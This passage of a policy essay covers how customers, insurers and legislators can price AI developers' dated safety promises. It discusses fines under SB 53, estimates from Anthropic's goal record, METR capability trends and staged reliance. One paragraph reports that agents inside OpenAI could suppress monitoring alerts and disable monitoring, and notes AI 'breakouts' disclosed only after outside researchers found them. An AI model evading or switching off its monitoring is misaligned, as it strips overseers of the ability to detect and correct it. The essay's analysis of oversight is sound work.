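The fines have to make honesty the developer's cheapest option. Suppose admitting a missed goal costs it $3 million in goodwill. A $20 million fine for silence will nearly always cost more than admitting the failure, because silence is easy to detect. A false claim of success is harder to detect, and if the chance of detection is 20%, the same fine costs an expected $4 million, only slightly more than admitting the failure. Under SB 53's $1 million maximum, the expected fine would be $200,000, so a developer that feared only the fine would lie.

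This rule would make ambitious, precise promises worthwhile again. In the earlier example, the developer had a 50% chance of missing such a promise. If a miss now costs it $3 million in goodwill rather than a fine, the promise is worth $3.5 million on average, up from a loss of $3 million. But if the ambitious, vague promise is still worth $4 million, the developer will choose it instead. The law would therefore also have to require a test for each goal, so that it is clear what a report of success means.

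SB 53 already contains parts of this rule. A large developer that materially changes its framework has to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, and the law bans misleading claims of compliance. But the duty to explain changes applies only to the framework the law requires, so a developer can avoid it by putting its dated goals in a voluntary document. Legislators could extend the duty to any dated safety goal a large developer publishes. Some developers might then publish fewer goals, unless the law also required a minimum set.

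A regulator applying the rule would have to be careful not to punish companies for disclosing problems. California's complaint draws partly on OpenAI's own disclosures, including incidents the company had begun to report voluntarily. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) cites OpenAI's October report that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. The state needs such evidence if OpenAI broke the law, but other developers may conclude that keeping quiet is safer. A court could reduce that risk by setting lower penalties for incidents a company reported promptly than for those it hid. But the court would have to know about the hidden incidents, and Reuters reports that AI companies disclosed some breakouts only after independent researchers had found them.

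Explaining a revision also doesn't protect someone who relied on the original date. If a developer postpones a safeguard with a week's notice and a good reason, a hospital that planned around it is still unprotected. The hospital can ask for compensation in its contract, but people who never bought the model have no contract. To protect them, legislators would have to decide which safeguards a developer must have before it trains or releases a dangerous model, and require those safeguards whether or not the developer promised them.

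## How much credit should an overseer give, and for which decisions?

Until legislators require particular safeguards, overseers such as customers, insurers and regulators have to decide how far to rely on the ones developers promise. They can ignore a promise until someone verifies it, trust each developer as far as its record supports, or give generous credit to encourage developers to disclose more. Many overseers will need more than one of these policies because their decisions have very different stakes.

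### Three policies

An overseer who gives no credit until someone verifies a promise doesn't have to judge the developer's sincerity. She also gives the developer a reason to invite testers in, because an unproven safeguard gets no credit. This policy suits decisions that are hard to reverse and could harm many people, such as allowing the release of a dangerous model. Some critics of METR come close to this policy. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that they question whether METR can act as a check on Anthropic while relying on its cooperation. Such critics may not accept even METR's findings as verification.

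For smaller decisions, the policy ignores useful information. A hospital that follows it can't prefer a developer that has kept most of its promises to one that has broken most of them. The hospital also can't use promises of restraint, which nobody can verify until the situation they cover arises.

Giving developers credit in proportion to their record suits decisions that an overseer makes often and can tolerate getting wrong occasionally, such as choosing a supplier or setting an insurance premium. It gives developers a reason to keep even minor promises, since each broken one reduces the credit they get for the next. Wang and colleagues provide the kind of evidence this approach needs by scoring sixteen companies on the same eight promises. They also want companies to report on each commitment six months after making it, partly to show whether the commitment changed what they did.

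The case for giving credit generously is that developers who disclose information take risks that silent ones avoid, because competitors can use the information and critics can quote it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged this when he published internal figures on how well the company's models predict text. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi collected the reactions. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, thanked OpenAI and added, "More than Anthropic did!" In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam calls for a "race to the top" on transparency among companies.

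Generous credit suits small, reversible decisions, such as which of two similar developers to invite to a trial. But Kokotajlo thanked OpenAI for information it had already released, and he didn't say he would now trust the company's promises more. An overseer can reward a developer's openness with praise or a place in a trial while still judging its next promise on the evidence.

### Turning a promise into a probability

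An overseer needs a number to give credit in proportion to a developer's record. This applies, for example, to Anthropic's "eyes on everything" goal, which is to have AI searching central records of all the company's critical development work by 1 January 2027.

She first has to restate the goal so that she could tell if the developer missed it. Wang and colleagues took their yes-or-no questions from the commitments' own wording, so some of the questions were vague. One was whether a company "empowers" its trust and safety teams, and the researchers had to develop more specific criteria as they scored. An overseer should settle her criteria before the developer announces a result. She might write, "On 1 January, the central records cover at least 95% of the projects on a list fixed in December, and AI searches all of them for threats from outsiders, staff and models."

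Next she chooses a reference class. Central record-keeping resembles an ordinary computing project, and roughly half of the software products in Bayus's study came out within three months of the announced date. Buehler's students met their own dates 30% to 44% of the time. A starting estimate of 50% is therefore reasonable, perhaps slightly generous.

She then updates that estimate on the developer's own record. A simple way is to treat the starting estimate as a small imaginary record and add the real one to it. If the imaginary record has *a* kept promises and *b* broken ones, and the developer has really kept *k* promises out of *n*, the new estimate is

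(a + k) / (a + b + n)

The imaginary record of two kept and two broken promises sets the starting estimate at 50% and gives it the weight of four real promises. Anthropic met three of its seven closed Roadmap goals by the strict count, which gives (2 + 3) / (4 + 7), or 5/11, about 45%. It met six by the generous count, which gives 8/11, about 73%. An overseer who needs the measure delivered as described and on time should use the strict figure.

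The two-and-two starting point is an assumption, and other people could reasonably choose differently.

| Imaginary record | Starting estimate | After three kept of seven | After six kept of seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 43% | 86% |
| 1 kept, 1 broken | 50% | 44% | 78% |
| 2 kept, 2 broken | 50% | 45% | 73% |
| 5 kept, 5 broken | 50% | 47% | 65% |
| 8 kept, 2 broken | 80% | 65% | 82% |
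| 2 kept, 8 broken | 20% | 29% | 47% |

On the strict count, an overseer who starts at 50% ends up near 45%, however firmly she held her starting view. Someone who starts with a firm opinion for or against the developer will still mostly hold it after seven results. So two people who disagree about Anthropic should compare their starting points before they argue about the record.

The overseer should lower her estimate further because Anthropic grades itself. Outsiders can inspect the finished work for only one of the three strict successes. If she thinks there is an 80% chance that Anthropic's verdict on each of the other two would hold up under an outside check, the three successes count as 2.6 and her estimate falls from 45% to 42%. The same adjustment lowers the generous estimate from 73% to 64%, because five of the six successes behind it depend on Anthropic's word.

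Evidence that work is under way can raise the estimate again. A 42% chance is odds of about 0.72 to 1. Suppose Anthropic announced in mid-December that its records covered four fifths of its critical work. If a developer on course to meet the goal is 1.5 times as likely to announce this as one that will miss it, the odds rise to 1.08 to 1, or 52%. If METR then confirmed the figure, and confirmation is three times as likely for a developer on course as for one that will miss the goal, the odds would rise to 3.2 to 1, or 76%. Without a figure for coverage, the estimate stays at 42%.

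General evidence of effort should count for less. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's documented work on safety and alignment, measured in weeks of staff time, rose by 77% between January and September. That increase makes it more likely that OpenAI will finish some of its safety work, but it doesn't show which promises the extra time is going toward.

The overseer also needs to estimate how late the work will be, since she may be able to wait. Anthropic gave itself just over ten months for the monitoring goal. In the third experiment of Buehler's studies, school assignments took 18% longer than predicted and honours theses took 64% longer. Similar overruns would make Anthropic between two and seven months late. Students are a rough guide to a company, but she can use this range to divide the remaining 58% probability among later outcomes. She might put the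 chance of delivery at 42% by January, 60% by April and 75% by July, and leave 25% for a longer delay, a smaller system under the same name, or no system.

None of these figures measures whether the system would be good enough. If she again gives it an even chance of catching sabotage, the probability that she will have that protection in January is only 21%. She should estimate timing and quality separately, because a firmer deadline might make the system more likely to arrive on time, but only a better system would improve the odds of catching sabotage.

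This procedure works best when the new promise requires about as much sacrifice from the developer as the old ones did. For a promise that requires much more, such as keeping a profitable model off the market, an overseer can count each small promise as, say, a tenth of a large one. If the developer kept three of seven small promises, her estimate is then 2.3/4.7, or 49%. If it kept six, her estimate is 2.6/4.7, or 55%. Both are close to the 50% she started from. She also has reason to start lower, because four leading developers have weakened or dropped their pledges to pause. If she started with one kept promise and three broken ones in the imaginary record, she would end at 28% or 34%.

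### A late safeguard may meet a stronger model

Anthropic moved the first phase of its secure-environment project from 15 May to 30 September, a delay of 138 days. AI models improve a good deal in that time. METR measures their progress with the "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of a human expert's work, that a model completes half the time. METR (2026) calculated in January that the time horizon had doubled every 130.8 days since 2023, and every 196.5 days over the full series of models since 2019. Over a 138-day delay, it would grow by a factor of 2.1 at the faster rate and 1.6 at the slower one.

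The doubling time holds up fairly well under different analyses. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the human experts took, and the doubling time changed by less than 10%. The horizons themselves were much less certain. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warns that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and records a correction it made to its method in March, after the January estimates. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure. So it is safer to say that the delay lasted roughly one doubling than to rely on the exact factor.

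Naam thinks these measurements greatly overstate what AI can do in real work. On METR's tasks, Claude Mythos Preview has an 80% chance of completing one that takes a person four hours. Using the companies' own data, Naam estimates that the equivalent task length for real research work is about 16 minutes inside OpenAI, after some adjustments, and nine minutes inside Google. He also finds that this length is growing more slowly than in the forecasts. But OpenAI's figures still show fast improvement. Its agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% to 46% between March and October. If that rise was steady, a delay of four and a half months would add about 15 percentage points.

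The pace matters especially for the monitoring goal because Anthropic tied it to a level of capability as well as a date, so the deadline arrives sooner if the models improve faster. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains that the company plans to have the monitoring in place by the time AI doubles the speed of its research progress.

Anthropic may already have crossed its threshold. METR spent 11 weeks inside the company and estimated that in October it was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). METR's best guess was that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded that Anthropic had probably crossed the threshold. She works at METR but had no part in the investigation and saw only the public version. Anthropic said in the prospectus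 for its share offering that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. If Cotra is right, a monitoring system finished on 1 January would meet its scheduled date but arrive at least two months after the threshold was crossed, and that delay matters more than the schedule.

Overseers should therefore compare the safeguard's date with the model's date. Suppose a developer plans to finish a safeguard on the day it starts using a new model, then delays the safeguard by 138 days and the model by 42. It will use the model for 96 days without the safeguard. If it delayed both by 138 days, there would be no such gap. A regulator who can influence the wording should ask the developer to commit to finishing the safeguard "before we use any model that can do X" as well as by a set date, and to name the strongest model on which it has tested the safeguard.

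### When 70% is enough

Suppose an overseer has worked through these steps and puts the chance of a promise being kept, with a safeguard good enough for her purpose, at 70%. Whether she should rely on it depends on what caution would cost her and what she would lose if the promise failed. If caution costs C, the loss from misplaced reliance is L, and p is the probability that the promise holds, relying is the cheaper choice when

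(1 − p) × L < C

To use invented figures, a hospital might lose $1 million in benefits if it waits for a safeguard before buying a model, and $2 million if it buys now and the safeguard never arrives. A legislature might impose $100 million in costs on developers if it requires the safeguard, and leave the public exposed to $2 billion in harm if it drops the bill and the developer breaks its promise.

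| Decision | Cost of caution | Loss if the promise fails | Expected loss from relying at 70% | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital buys now | $1 million | $2 million | $0.6 million | above 50% |
| Legislature drops the bill | $100 million | $2 billion | $600 million | above 95% |

The hospital should buy, and the legislature should pass the bill, even though they agree about the developer. Given that agreement, each decision depends only on the ratio of what the overseer would give up by being cautious to what it stands to lose. That ratio is one half for the hospital and one twentieth for the legislature.

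The calculation for the legislature assumes the law would work perfectly. If the law would prevent only 60% of the harm, the legislature could drop the bill at a 92% chance that the promise will be kept, instead of 95%, but that is still far above 70%. A law would also cover every large developer, not just the one that made the promise. If six developers each had an independent 70% chance of keeping the same promise, the chance that all six would keep it would be about 12%.

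A short record of kept promises can't make an overseer 95% confident that a developer will keep its next one. If she starts from the equivalent of two kept promises and two broken ones, the developer would have to keep 36 comparable promises in a row. Anthropic closed seven Roadmap goals in eight months, and at that pace 36 would take almost three and a half years without a miss. A good test can raise confidence much faster. Suppose 96% of safeguards that work would pass it, and only 12% of those that don't. One pass raises the estimated chance that a safeguard works from 70% to about 95%. So for decisions with very high stakes, a policy of giving no credit until someone verifies the promise follows from the arithmetic, even for an overseer who thinks well of the developer.

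An insurer can price its uncertainty about whether a safeguard exists, instead of either relying on the safeguard or refusing coverage. Suppose a failure would cost the insurer $10 million, and the chance of one is 3% with the safeguard and 10% without it. If there is a 70% chance that the safeguard exists, the expected cost is $510,000, which the insurer can include in the premium.

### Relying in stages

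Other overseers can also avoid an all-or-nothing decision by limiting how much they have at stake until better evidence arrives. An overseer who will accept an expected loss of T should put at most T / (1 − p) at risk. The table shows this limit for a hospital group that will accept an expected loss of $600,000 and starts from the 42% estimate. The last step assumes that a developer whose safeguard works is five times as likely to pass a public test as one whose safeguard doesn't.

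| Latest evidence | Chance the safeguard is in place as described | Most the group should have at stake |
|---|---|---|
| The promise and the developer's record | 42% | $1.0 million |
| The developer reports good progress | 52% | $1.2 million |
| An outside evaluator confirms the progress | 76% | $2.5 million |
| The safeguard passes a test, and the evaluator publishes the results | 94% | $10.3 million |

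The hospital group could begin with scheduling and billing, and keep the model away from patient records until the last stage. Most of the increase comes from that stage, so a developer that wants large customers has a strong reason to reach it.

METR's work at Anthropic shows why confirmation by an evaluator should be its own stage. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe the kinds of evidence it had to leave out. An overseer learns more from this assessment than from Anthropic's own account, because METR's staff saw the data and had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. But she can't check their reasoning, and METR acknowledged that much of the hidden evidence could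 be interpreted in more than one way.

Reliance should also fall when the evidence gets worse. If the developer misses a reporting date, replaces the tested model or discovers a gap in the safeguard, the hospital should return to an earlier stage until someone has tested the new version. Going back is easier if the contract lists those events, because staff may have come to depend on the model by the time one occurs.

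Legislators can also work in stages, by passing the law now and exempting any developer whose safeguard has passed an independent test within the past year. The law would add little burden for developers that keep their promises, and would still protect the public from those that don't. This is safer than postponing the bill, because legislators may not have the votes when they return to it.

### Few results, easy goals and new kinds of promise

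With only seven results and the two-and-two starting point, the strict record is consistent with a true success rate from about 22% to 70%. One more result would move the 45% estimate to 50% if Anthropic met the goal, or to 42% if it missed. A hospital making one purchase can still use the average, because its expected loss depends only on that. But the uncertainty matters to an insurer whose customers rely on many promises by the same developer. If the developer's success rate were known to be 45%, the chance of it breaking all ten of ten promises would be about 0.2%. Allowing for the possibility that the rate is much lower raises that chance to 1.6%, so the insurer should hold more money in reserve than the 45% estimate alone would suggest.

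A developer can raise its score by setting easy goals. An overseer can measure the effect by recalculating the score without them. Without the two modest goals due on 1 April, Anthropic's strict record is two of five and its generous record is four of five. The strict estimate barely changes, from 45% to 44%, while the generous estimate falls from 73% to 67%.

Removing easy goals from an assessment afterwards doesn't stop a developer from choosing them. An overseer who hands out rewards, such as points in a bidding process, should base them on the chance of success multiplied by how much the measure would reduce the risk. Suppose one developer has a 95% chance of meeting a goal that would prevent one serious incident a year, and another has a 50% chance of meeting one that would prevent ten. On average, the first goal would prevent 0.95 incidents a year and the second would prevent five.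 The second developer deserves more encouragement, even though a hospital should be less willing to assume that this developer's safeguard will arrive.

Promises without precedent are the hardest to judge. Anthropic has promised to delay a highly capable model if the company has a clear lead over its rivals and lacks a strong argument that the model is safe. No developer has publicly faced that exact choice, so overseers have no past outcomes to go on. Parts of the promise do have precedents. OpenAI's pauses, for example, suggest that a large developer can stop training, but they don't show whether Anthropic's directors would give up a lead worth billions.

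The overseer can then start from how confident it needs to be to make its decision. Reasonable people might put the chance of Anthropic keeping this promise anywhere between 20% and 80%. A legislature that needs 95% to drop a bill doesn't have to settle that disagreement, because even the highest estimate is too low. A business that needs only 50% has to settle it, but if it can't, it could ask Anthropic to agree in the contract to cover the loss if Anthropic breaks the promise, and treat a refusal as a reason to wait.
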